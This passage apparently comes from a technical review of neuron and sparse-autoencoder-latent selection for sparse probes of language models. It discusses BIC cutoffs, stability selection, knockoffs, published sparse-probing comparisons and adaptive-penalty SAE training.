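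A short list can also come from a property that many neurons carry. Suppose that 1,000 of the 8,192 neurons each have an effect of 0.02, again with uncorrelated neurons, 10,000 independent examples and a noise variance of 1. These 1,000 neurons together explain 29% of the variance in the label. Each effect is two standard errors, below BIC's cutoff of 3.03 standard errors, so BIC selects only about 150 of them, plus about 17 irrelevant neurons. A second sample would also give about 150 real neurons, but only about 23 would appear on both lists. The estimated effects of the selected real neurons would also be at least 50% too large, because only estimates above 0.030 pass the cutoff.

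*High-dimensional regression in practice* includes a simulation with 20 strong effects and 20 effects a tenth as large. The lasso, the elastic net and SCAD all failed to detect the weak ones. Adaptive ridge was not tested, but its cutoff also makes weak effects hard to detect.

Something similar can happen when a model stores the same information in several places. *BLADE* (2026) selects a few layers of Qwen3 models to predict when a model has reasoned enough to answer. Over ten runs on the same data split, the average Jaccard overlap between the selected sets (shared layers divided by distinct layers across both sets) was 0.12 for the larger model and 0.13 for the smaller one. The accuracy score, for which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, had a standard deviation of at most 0.004 between runs, so no single set of layers was the only location of the information.

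Researchers can check whether a property is spread across many neurons by plotting a probe's performance against the number of neurons it uses and comparing it with a ridge probe on the whole layer. If performance keeps rising as neurons are added, no short list of neurons fully accounts for where the information is. This happened with a falsehood probe described in the next section, which needed about 1,024 neurons.

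### The oracle property near the cutoff

The oracle theorems for the adaptive lasso and BAR show that these methods identify the neurons with real effects as n grows, assuming each effect stays fixed. Under that assumption, every real effect eventually lies far above the cutoff, but at any actual sample size, some may lie close to it. If a neuron's true effect is exactly at BIC's cutoff, BIC would miss it in half of all samples.

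An estimator with ideal large-sample behaviour can still give poor results, as a classic example by the statistician Joseph Hodges shows. Hodges' estimator of a mean is the sample average, except that it is 0 whenever the average's absolute value is at most n^(−1/4). As n grows, it becomes as accurate as the average for any fixed nonzero mean and far more accurate for a mean of 0. But with 10,000 observations and a variance of 1, the cutoff is 0.1 and the standard error of the average is 0.01. A true mean of 0.08 is eight standard errors from zero, yet the estimator returns 0 in about 98% of samples, and its mean squared error is about 63 times that of the average. With more data, the problem moves to smaller means, and the estimator's worst-case error grows relative to that of the average.

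Wu and Zhou (2016), in *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection*, summarise Leeb and Pötscher's case against oracle estimators. Leeb and Pötscher's simulations showed that several of these estimators do poorly when true effects are near zero. They also found that the simulations originally published in support of SCAD happened to avoid the problematic values. Wu and Zhou construct Hodges-type estimators that have the oracle property but still perform poorly, and conclude that the property alone doesn't justify a method.

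Defenders can reply that the theorems suit problems in which real effects are either zero or clearly large, an assumption statisticians call a "beta-min" condition. A researcher who wants only the few dominant neurons may accept this. Defenders can also point out that Wu and Zhou's benchmark, ordinary least squares, has no unique solution when neurons outnumber examples. Some weakness on effects near zero is also hard to avoid. Wu and Zhou cite Yang, who argues that no criterion can combine BIC's ability to find the true model with AIC's guarantee about worst-case error. These replies support the claim that certain strong neurons matter, but they don't show that the other neurons are unimportant.

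### Stability selection

Stability selection limits the number of false selections without a guess at the number of real candidates. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's procedure works with any selection method:

1. Draw half of the observations at random, without replacement.
2. Run the selection method on them and record the support.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep the candidates that appear in at least a share π of the runs, with π usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

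If each run selects q candidates on average, the expected number of false selections in the final list is at most

q²/[(2π − 1)p].

With 8,192 neurons, q = 50 selections per run and π = 0.9, the limit is 0.38. The researcher can choose λ to keep q low enough for the desired limit, so λ no longer has to reflect the true number of features. In the vitamin example, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out from the noise under stability selection, compared with three on the ordinary lasso path.

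The bound assumes independent observations and a method at least as good as random guessing. It also assumes that irrelevant candidates are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to be selected. Neurons violate this last assumption, because an irrelevant neuron correlated with a relevant one is selected more often than other irrelevant neurons.

*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) removes the last two assumptions. It repeatedly splits the data into two separate halves and runs the selection method on both. The guarantee holds for any selection method, including adaptive ridge, but it limits a different kind of error, the number of selected candidates that the method would rarely choose from half of the data. An irrelevant neuron therefore doesn't count as an error if adaptive ridge consistently chooses it because it resembles relevant ones.

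To use adaptive ridge this way, a researcher must fix the penalty λ in advance or choose it separately within each half. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) states this condition for its own extension of the theorem. Any screening that uses the labels must meet the same condition. For halves of 5,000 documents, the penalty that matches BIC is log(5,000)/4 = 2.13.

*SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for analysing genetic sequences, warns its users that the bound is less useful for short lists of candidates. With 20 selections per run and π = 0.9, the bound for the 234 coarse components of Gemma-2-2B is 2.1 false selections.

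Selections can be split among near-copies of a feature here, as they are across random starting weights, so each copy is selected less often. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove this for the lasso in a simple setting. They also simulated ten stand-ins for one important hidden variable, each with a correlation of 0.9 to it, and found that the stand-ins were selected less often than many weaker candidates. Faletto and Bien show that counting selections by cluster solves the problem and preserves the error guarantees.

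In *High-dimensional regression in practice*, stability selection usually had the highest precision, above 80% in some scenarios with independent candidate features. But it found fewer of the true features, and its precision advantage mostly disappeared in some correlated designs and when the noise was strong.

Chen and colleagues applied stability selection to 1.77 million neurons, using an elastic net, 20 half-size resamples and a cutoff of 60%. This selected between 30 and 224 neurons per citation field, counting only those whose activity was associated with errors. They state that the bound on false selections is well below one, which requires each run to select far fewer than 595 neurons on average. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron passed the cutoff.

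Many of the references may be near-repeats, because the model wrote roughly 12,000 of them on only 50 topics, in eight citation styles. Half-samples of individual references would then overlap in content, and shuffling individual labels would hide this problem because near-repeats could get different labels. Drawing half-samples and shuffling labels by whole topic would be a stronger test.

Rare properties need a different kind of resampling. Nadeem and Jabri (2023), in *Stable variable ranking and selection in regularized logistic regression*, repeatedly combine all the positive examples with an equal number of negative ones, then average each candidate's rank by coefficient size across the runs. This works with ridge regression as well as the lasso, so it should also suit adaptive ridge. However, it has no comparable bound on false selections, and it can't show how much the list depends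 on the positive examples, because every run uses the same ones.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the false discovery rate instead of the number of false selections. In *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, Barber and Candès (2014) create an artificial copy of each candidate without using the labels. Each copy has the same correlations with all other candidates as the original does, but resembles the original as little as possible.

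A selection method then receives the originals and the copies together. In the lasso version, each candidate gets a score W, whose size is the largest λ at which either the original or its copy enters the model. The score is positive if the original enters first and negative if the copy does. For an irrelevant candidate, both signs are equally likely, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many large positive scores are false. The "knockoff+" rule finds the smallest threshold t for which

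(1 + number of scores at or below −t)/(number of scores at or above t) ≤ q,

and selects every candidate with a score of at least t. The false discovery rate is then at most q, whatever the number of real candidates or the size of their effects. Because of the 1 in the formula, a target of q = 0.1 yields either at least ten candidates or none, so the rule can't deliver a list of three neurons.

The proof assumes a linear model with independent Gaussian noise and more observations than candidates. The scores may depend only on the correlations between columns and between each column and the label, and swapping a candidate with its copy must reverse the sign of its score. Linear adaptive ridge with equal starting weights and a fixed penalty satisfies both conditions if each candidate's score, W, is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its copy's coefficient.

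Knockoffs are weak when neurons are correlated. In the simplest construction, every standardised neuron has a correlation of 1 − s with its knockoff copy, and s cannot exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. If even one pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.99, every copy therefore has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original, which makes copies and originals very hard to tell apart. Other constructions let s differ between neurons.

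Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to SAE latents from Pythia-70M, a small language model. The task was to classify 4,096 film-review sentences as positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, and a lasso-type logistic regression selected 129 of those 512 at q = 0.1. If the guarantee held, about 13 or fewer of the 129 would be false on average.

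The guarantee is doubtful here. Logistic regression requires a version called Model-X knockoffs, which assumes that the joint distribution of the candidates is known. Enkhbayar approximated it with a Gaussian, although SAE latents are often exactly zero, and one of the highest-scoring latents was active on only 5% of sentences. Enkhbayar describes the 75% of latents that were not selected as noise or spurious correlations, but some may be real, because the method limits false selections, not missed ones.

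Both Enkhbayar and Chen and colleagues used lasso-type penalties. The argument for combining adaptive ridge with either form of error control is theoretical.

### What to report

A researcher should publish results for the whole path instead of a single list of neurons. For each λ, the report should give the number of neurons, which ones they are, and the probe's performance on held-out documents, with a ridge probe on the full layer for comparison. Readers can then see whether a result such as "12 neurons" falls at a clear bend in the curve of performance against neuron count or at an arbitrary point on it.

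Selection frequencies across resampled documents show which entries are dependable. When correlated neurons are selected in place of one another, each can have a low frequency even if the signal is real, so frequencies are also computed for the group. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a study of language-specific neurons, also records how often each neuron's effect keeps the same sign across resamples, and can replace neurons that fall below a threshold such as 90%.

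Overlap between lists is informative only alongside their length. In the BERT study, some combinations of a strict penalty and a small sample selected no neurons at all, which gave a perfect but meaningless overlap of 1. Where possible, the lists should also come from two halves of the data with no documents in common, which is a stricter test than comparing a sample with the full set that contains it. *RACE* (2026) ranks neurons in a Qwen3 model on coding problems and compares the top 1% of MLP neurons from smaller samples with the top 1% from all 378 problems. The overlap was 0.58 with 10 problems and 0.89 with 200, but it had to reach 1 eventually because the smaller samples were part of the full set.

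## Does better subset selection give better sparse probes?

The choice of selection method makes only a small difference on held-out text, as long as the method beats picking neurons at random. The main evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who compared several ways to choose a probe's neurons. No known study has included adaptive ridge in such a comparison, though searches have been limited.

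### Ways of choosing k neurons

The French neurons were one case in a larger experiment, in which Gurnee and colleagues tested over 100 yes-or-no properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included the programming language of a file, the part of speech of a word and the occupation of a named person. For each property and layer, they chose k neurons, fitted a logistic regression to those neurons alone and tested it on held-out data.

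They first reduced each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference, which is a neuron's average activation on examples with the property minus its average on examples without it. The simplest selection method also uses mean differences, taking the k neurons with the largest ones. It is very fast, but it scores each neuron separately, so the neurons it selects may all carry the same information.

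This filter can remove a neuron that is informative only in combination with others. For example, suppose neuron A's activation is the sum of a French signal and an equally variable farming signal, while neuron B carries only the farming signal. If French passages mention farming as often as other passages do, B has a mean difference of zero and the filter removes it. A alone has a correlation of 0.71 with the French signal, but A minus B reproduces that signal exactly. Adaptive ridge can't find this pair if it is run only on the neurons that pass the filter.

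The comparison included two other scores that rate each neuron separately. The F-statistic compares the gap between the class averages with the spread inside each class, and mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. A fourth method, L1 ranking, fits one logistic regression with a lasso penalty to all the neurons left after filtering and selects the k neurons with the largest coefficients. Because it fits the neurons together, it can account for overlap between them.

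The fifth method, optimal sparse probing, uses an exact solver based on cutting planes. The solver computes the lowest achievable loss for a given set of k neurons, and the same calculation gives a lower bound on the loss of every other set. It then tries the set with the lowest known bound, computes that set's actual loss, adds the new bounds and repeats. It can stop once the best loss found is no higher than the lowest remaining bound, because no other set can then do better.

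This guarantee applies only to the solver's loss, which includes a ridge penalty that often had to be fairly high for the search to finish quickly. Gurnee and colleagues also limited the solver to 60 seconds and to the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences, which still allow about 537 million sets of eight.

### How adaptive thresholding resembles adaptive ridge

Gurnee and colleagues also proposed adaptive thresholding, which is the closest of their methods to adaptive ridge. It fits a logistic regression with an elastic net penalty, keeps the k neurons with the largest coefficients, refits the model to those neurons and repeats with a smaller k. They used it to go from 256 neurons to one.

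Both methods use the coefficients from one fit to decide which neurons matter in the next, and neither normally readmits a neuron that has dropped out. The main difference is how abruptly they remove neurons. Adaptive thresholding removes every neuron below a certain rank at once and leaves the penalty on the rest unchanged. Adaptive ridge raises the penalty on weak neurons over several rounds, so a neuron may recover if a competing neuron's coefficient shrinks. However, adaptive thresholding gives exactly k neurons, whereas a researcher using adaptive ridge must try several values of λ to get a given number.

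Adaptive thresholding can make mistakes if k falls too quickly. Suppose two identical neurons share an effect of 0.9, so each has a coefficient of 0.45, and an unrelated neuron has a coefficient of 0.5. Going straight from three neurons to one would keep the unrelated neuron, which is the weaker predictor. Going from three to two would remove one of the copies, and the refit would give the other copy the full 0.9, so the next step would correctly keep that copy.

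The published comparison of methods leaves out adaptive thresholding, so it gives no evidence on whether gradual selection works better than a single ranking.

### Small differences in performance

The table gives F1 scores averaged over models and properties, using the best layer in each case. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged examples that have the property, with recall, the share of examples with the property that the probe flags. A perfect probe scores 1.

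| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 ranking | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Exact solver | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53 |

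With one neuron, the exact solver did no better than mean difference. With eight, it scored 0.012 higher than mean difference, and L1 ranking scored 0.016 higher. The gain looks larger when counted in neurons, because five from either method predicted as well as eight chosen by mean difference. A researcher who has to examine every neuron by hand might find the shorter list worthwhile.

L1 ranking was the weakest of the five selection methods at k = 1 and the strongest at k = 8. This is probably because a joint fit divides an effect among correlated neurons, so the neuron with the largest coefficient may not be the best single predictor. At larger k, avoiding redundant neurons matters more, which would favor a joint fit.

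A better approximation to L0 selection on the full layer might score higher than both the exact solver and L1 ranking, though the comparison doesn't show by how much. The solver could choose from only 50 neurons, while L1 ranking could choose from 1,024, and the solver often ran out of time when k was large. It also minimised a penalised loss rather than maximising F1.

### Why the score can't identify the right neurons

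A probe can perform almost as well when the selection method picks the wrong neuron. Suppose that one neuron alone explains 20% of the variance in a label, and that the method instead picks another neuron that has a correlation of 0.95 with the first and no other information about the label. The second neuron still explains about 18% of the variance.

Many neurons may be close substitutes in this sense. Gurnee and colleagues trained single-neuron probes for two-word phrases such as "social security" in early layers of Pythia 1B. Usually one to five neurons did notably better than the rest, but all of the top 50 had high F1 scores. Even eight random neurons averaged an F1 of 0.755 across the whole experiment, probably in part because they came from the filtered lists.

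Held-out performance can therefore rule out a poor set, but it can't determine which of several good sets is correct. This leaves adaptive ridge little room to show an advantage. Small gains are also hard to measure for a single property, because an accuracy of 0.90 on 2,000 test examples has a standard error of about 0.007. The gains of 0.012 and 0.016 in the table are averages over many probes, which makes them clearer than they would be in a single probe.

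The logistic loss is more sensitive than F1 because it also depends on how confident the probe is. In the tests on two-word phrases, the loss fell steadily as k grew, then levelled off at a fairly sharp bend. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the bend may indicate how many neurons the model uses to represent a phrase. That could help a researcher choose how many neurons to list, but many different lists of that length could still have a similar loss.

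### When no short list works

Some properties have no good sparse probe. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a "falsehood" neuron using true and false completions of factual statements. Probes with few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until about k = 1,024, where it reached 90% in the best layer. The filter normally kept 1,024 neurons, so the gains may have stopped there because no more were available. Gurnee and colleagues think the probe detected a general pattern of confusion after an unexpected completion rather than a representation of falsehood.

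For particular prefixes and suffixes, a dense probe was also fairly accurate and sparse probes did poorly. The likely reason here is that this information comes with the word itself, so the model doesn't need dedicated neurons for it.

Even when adding neurons helps, k need not be the number of neurons that encode one feature. Pythia 6.9B has separate neurons for several sports, so a probe for "athlete" needs several of them, although each has its own meaning. A researcher can recognise this case because usually only one of the sports neurons is active for a given athlete. The combination is harder to recognise in a property such as "living female footballer", which may combine three neurons that are active together. The best k also depends on the model. Larger models needed fewer neurons for programming languages and facts about people, but about the same number for parts of speech.

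### Sparse probes on SAE latents

SAE latents should suit sparse probes better than neurons do, because an SAE is meant to separate concepts that share neurons. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, selects one, two or five latents by mean difference and trains a probe on them. On Gemma-2-2B, probes on the same number of coordinates of the residual stream (the running total of the layers' outputs) scored 0.65, and all the SAEs did clearly better. This baseline is easy to beat, since nothing in the model's design ties a feature to a single coordinate. Different SAE designs had similar scores.

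*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared sparse autoencoder probes with stronger baselines on 113 classification tasks, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. The sparse autoencoder probes were logistic regressions with a lasso penalty, fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activations differed most between classes. The baselines used the model's ordinary activations and included ridge-penalised logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

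For each task, they picked the probe with the best validation score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, which slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also didn't improve average performance when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, ordinary logistic regression outperformed SAE probes on average when some labels were wrong or when the test data differed from the training data.

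Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues think weak baselines may explain the difference. The earlier study took the maximum of each latent and each ordinary activation over all the words in a text, which suits latents much better than ordinary activations. With latents pooled this way, SAE probes beat baselines that used only the last word in 19.6% of tasks, compared with 2.2% for last-word latents. The share fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine information from all the words using learned weights.

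These results don't show whether the researchers chose poor latents or the latents lacked the necessary information. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes with more latents did better, so limiting the number of latents hurt performance. But artificial data suggest that the SAE also loses information, which adaptive ridge can't recover. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from known features. Ordinary probes trained on those activations detected the features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88.

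A good probe score is also weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts fixed at or near random values. These scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used artificial data to check probe scores against the true features. With 16 latents per probe, nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, although the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Accuracy was a better guide to this similarity with smaller probes. The rank correlation between the two was 0.70 with one latent and 0.76 with four, but 0.49 with 16. A probe with many latents can probably compensate for the errors in each one.

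Chanin also shuffled the dictionary directions of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent had the wrong direction. The probe scores stayed the same, because a probe uses only the latents' activations. Probing therefore can't test whether a selected latent has the right direction, which matters if a researcher wants to use that latent to change the model's behaviour.

Better-designed probe tests can at least reduce noise. Chanin found that the most reliable measure in the audit was a newer version of the *SAEBench* test, with 113 tasks instead of five and a lasso penalty chosen by cross-validation. With one latent, its standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.001, compared with 0.009 for the original. The extra tasks probably explain most of this improvement, since lasso can't choose between latents when there is only one.

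### Testing on changed data

Changing the test data can reveal differences between latents that do not appear on ordinary held-out text. One latent in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues identified sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. When the sentences were translated into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase. On English text alone, this latent would be hard to distinguish from one that responds to the concept in any language.

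Kantamneni and colleagues also tried selecting latents by meaning. For three tasks, they had one language model describe the eight latents with the largest mean differences and another rank the descriptions by relevance to the task. In two of the tasks, keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on the changed data by 0.024 and 0.052 compared with using all eight. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the change in data, so irrelevant latents were not the main cause of the drop.

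### Selecting with the lasso across all layers

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu et al., 2026) comes closer to how a researcher might use adaptive ridge. It trains probes to distinguish ordinary English sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled, then evaluates the probes on sentences written to test grammar, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself".

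For the sparse probes, Wang and colleagues joined the residual streams of all layers into one list of candidates. They adjusted a lasso penalty until it kept between 0.01% and 0.5% of the candidates, then refitted a ridge-penalised probe to those candidates. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to 30 random sets of the same size. They call the candidates neurons, but these are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons like those in the experiments by Gurnee and colleagues.

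At the strictest setting, the lasso kept between about 4 and 16 coordinates, depending on the model, and the probes still worked well. Random sets of coordinates also contained useful information, so the signal was not confined to the selected ones. The lasso's advantage over random choice was largest when the fewest coordinates were kept. Similarly, in Pythia, the gap between choosing neurons at random and choosing them by mean difference narrowed from 0.259 with one neuron to 0.135 with eight.

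The locations of the selected coordinates are harder to interpret. Many were in the last layer, although whole-layer probes generally worked best in the middle of the model. The lasso may have favoured the last layer partly because activations in the residual stream tend to grow from layer to layer. A coordinate with larger activations needs a smaller coefficient, which the lasso penalises less. Wang and colleagues describe standardising the activations for their whole-layer probes but not for the lasso. Neighbouring layers also share much of their content, because each one adds to the same running total, so the lasso may have selected among nearly identical coordinates.

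Adaptive ridge could easily replace the lasso in this design, since the final probe is fitted separately. Held-out performance alone would again not show which method selected the right latents, but artificial data would allow a direct test. Chanin built classification tasks whose labels depend on two or three known features, and an ideal SAE whose latents are exactly the true features. A researcher could run adaptive ridge, the lasso and mean difference on those latents and count how many of the right ones each method selects.

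## What happened when adaptive penalties were used to train sparse autoencoders?

A selection method can choose only among the latents that an SAE has learned, so some researchers have tried adaptive penalties while training the SAE. The known test closest to adaptive ridge used a reweighted lasso, which kept more of the dictionary in use than a common alternative did but usually reconstructed the model's activations less well.

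### How training an SAE differs from fitting a probe

A probe solves one regression with a fixed list of candidates, and the same coefficients apply to every passage. An SAE in effect solves a separate regression for each word, with the dictionary directions as candidates and the latents' activations as coefficients. Different words use different latents, and the candidates change during training because the SAE is still learning its dictionary.

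Repeated reweighting would be slow for an SAE, which trains on hundreds of millions of words. In the basic design, an encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero. With 512 activations and a dictionary of 4,096 latents, the encoder needs about 2 million multiplications per word. A single round of adaptive ridge would need about a billion, even in the form suited to problems with more candidates than observations.

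### Shrinkage and the usual remedies

The basic sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to minimise reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the latents' activations, which shrinks the activations just as the lasso shrinks coefficients. In regression, refitting without the penalty corrects the shrinkage. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) found that rescaling the activations afterwards is not enough for an SAE, because it also learned its directions under the penalty.

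A gated SAE has one part that decides which latents are active and another that estimates how strongly, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first. It typically needed half as many active latents as a standard SAE for comparable reconstruction. Raters who did not know which SAE a latent came from scored its readability from 0 to 2. The gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average than the standard ones, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

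Rajamanoharan and colleagues also show that their gated encoder is equivalent to one with a JumpReLU, a function that leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. An L0 penalty on a single coefficient gives the same rule. TopK SAEs limit the number of active features more directly, by keeping only the k largest activations for each word. Adaptive penalties therefore have less to correct in a modern SAE than in a lasso regression.

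The main remaining problem is dead latents, which stop activating altogether. They receive no training signal from the reconstruction error, so they can't recover without help. Researchers often reset them or add an auxiliary loss to revive them.

### A reweighted lasso inside an SAE

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod propose a different remedy in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. Their adaptive elastic net SAE minimises the average over words of

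½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ wᵢhᵢ + λ₂ Σ hᵢ²,

where x is a word's activation vector, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and hᵢ is the activation of latent i, which cannot be negative. The last term is a constant ridge penalty. The weights come from

wᵢ = (r/(mᵢ + ε))^γ,

limited to the range from 0.01 to 10. Here mᵢ is a running average of latent i's activation over recent training data, and r is the mean of these averages among the most active latents. In the largest experiment, r covered the top 5% of latents and γ was 0.5. A latent with a quarter of the reference average then has a weight of 2, and one with a hundredth of it has a weight of 10.

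On Pythia 70M, the penalty weights all stayed at 1 for the first 4,000 training steps, then moved gradually to their adaptive values over the next 2,000. Without this warm-up, useful latents that happened to start out weak could receive the maximum penalty before the SAE had learned to use them, much as a poor first lasso fit can permanently exclude a candidate in MSA-lasso.

Besides using absolute values, the method differs from adaptive ridge by giving each latent one weight for all words. The weight is based on the latent's average activation, which depends on both how often and how strongly it is active. Suppose one latent has an activation of 5 on one word in 10,000, and another has an activation of 0.1 on half of all words. Their averages are 0.0005 and 0.05, so with γ = 0.5 the rare latent's weight is ten times as large, before any limits apply. Adaptive ridge applied to a single word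 would instead give the smaller weight to the latent with the stronger activation.

### Fewer dead latents, but usually worse reconstruction

Chaudhry and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data in which each input combined 16 of 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions. When the directions were independent, all methods worked reasonably well, and an adaptive lasso SAE without the ridge term settled near the true number of active latents. When the typical cosine similarity between directions was 0.9, the adaptive lasso SAE collapsed to fewer than two active latents under most settings.

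The table compares the full method with TopK on these highly correlated directions and on two language models. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces.

| Data | Active latents | Dead, TopK | Dead, adaptive | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | about 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Artificial | about 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.547 | 0.665 |
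| Pythia 70M | about 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M | about 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia 70M | about 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

On the artificial data, at the sparser setting, TopK had about 24 live latents for 1,024 true directions, while the adaptive method had about 605. But Chaudhry and colleagues don't list a comparison of the learned directions with the true ones among their measures, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra latents were correct.

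On the language models, the adaptive method always explained less variance. The gap was moderate on Pythia and large on Llama, where the adaptive SAE explained less variance with about 126 active latents than TopK did with 32. The adaptive SAE had fewer dead latents in every comparison except the sparsest one on Pythia.

The TopK baseline did not use the auxiliary loss that normally revives dead latents. Leaving it out equalised compute between the methods and showed how each performs without help, but it makes TopK look worse than it would in normal use.

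The results on overlap between latents are also mixed. For about 32 active latents on Pythia, the 90th percentile of overlap was 0.628 with the adaptive method and 0.329 with TopK. Chaudhry and colleagues mark their method's value as better on both Pythia and Llama, although it is the higher value on Pythia and the lower one on Llama. They did not test whether people can read the latents and leave that to future work.

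### Which part of the method helps?

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of the weights. The formula gives a small penalty weight to a latent with a high average activation and a large one to a latent that is rarely active. But in discussing the Pythia results, Chaudhry and colleagues write that reweighting penalises very active latents more strongly and so encourages the SAE to use neglected ones.

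The ridge term more plausibly explains why the adaptive method used the dictionary more broadly. It tends to spread an effect across similar latents, as it does across correlated candidates in a probe. With about 128 active latents on Pythia, the most active 10% of latents accounted for 48% of activity under the adaptive method and 86% under TopK.

The experiments do not cleanly separate the effects of the ridge term and the adaptive weights. An elastic net SAE, which has the ridge term but no adaptive weights, kept more than 200 latents active per word on Pythia. However, it was tested only with L1 penalties (λ₁) up to 0.01. The adaptive method used the same range for λ₁, but its weights could raise the penalty on weak latents to 0.1. A stronger uniform penalty might have made the elastic net sparse enough for a fair comparison.

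The weights also don't remove shrinkage as intended. With γ = 0.5, a latent would need an average activation 10,000 times the reference to reach the minimum weight of 0.01. No latent on Llama can reach that minimum, because the reference is the mean over about 6,550 latents and no latent's average can be more than about 6,550 times the mean. A latent at the reference level has a weight of 1, which is the ordinary L1 penalty. With about 128 active latents on Pythia, the total size of the reconstructed activations was 88% of the original, compared with 95% for TopK. Some of that loss probably reflects the poorer reconstruction rather than shrinkage.

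### What the support-recovery theorem covers

Chaudhry and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method finds the true set of latents without the lasso's irrepresentable condition. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Every real latent has an average activation above some positive minimum.
- The dictionary changes slowly enough for the running averages to converge to the averages under the ideal solution, which are zero for irrelevant latents.
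- The penalty becomes negligible for real latents and grows without limit for irrelevant ones.

Much of the theorem's result follows from the second assumption, because if the running averages of irrelevant latents already approach zero, the weights will separate those latents from the real ones. The theorem also takes the dictionary as given, so it doesn't show that training finds the right directions.

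The theorem recovers the set of latents that are useful anywhere in the data, but it does not identify the few that belong to a particular word. In the limit, the L1 penalty on every real latent vanishes, leaving a ridge regression with non-negative coefficients for each word. This regression can set some coefficients to zero, but it has no penalty designed to keep the number of nonzero coefficients small.

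The experiments were also far from meeting the third assumption. Chaudhry and colleagues state that, in practice, λ₁ times the maximum weight should be much larger than 1, but the largest value in their Pythia experiments was 0.1.

A second theorem supports the ridge term more clearly. It shows that, for fixed weights, the distance between the ideal latent activations for two inputs is at most 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times the distance between the inputs. With λ₂ = 0.0001, as on Llama, this factor is about 35. The bound is loose, but it holds even if some dictionary directions are identical, when the solution under L1 alone may not be unique.

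### Log penalties and other approximations to a count

Both reweighting methods reduce a log penalty, so an SAE can also be trained on that penalty directly. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did this by adding log(activation + ε) to the loss for each activation, where ε is a small constant. This comes closer than a single weight per latent to selecting latents adaptively for each word.

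On artificial data from three subspaces of four dimensions each, the ideal SAE would use four latents per subspace. An SAE trained with the log penalty used eight per subspace, while one trained with L1 used between eight and 11. But on activations from a Pythia model, the log penalty led to an average of 58.2 active latents, compared with 38.2 for L1 and 30 for TopK, with similar reconstruction errors. These counts depend partly on the threshold for counting a latent as active. On images of handwritten digits, Lu and colleagues found a clear gap between active and inactive latents under the log penalty but not under L1, so the L1 counts may be less reliable.

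The log penalty may have done poorly on Pythia because training stopped at a poor local minimum. Lu and colleagues prove that a simplified SAE with d latents can have 2ᵈ local minima for some inputs. But their proof also covers L1, so it can't explain why the log penalty did worse than L1. Their design adds noise to the latents during training, which removes these extra minima in the simplified case. On Pythia, it used 22.5 latents and had a lower error than the other methods.

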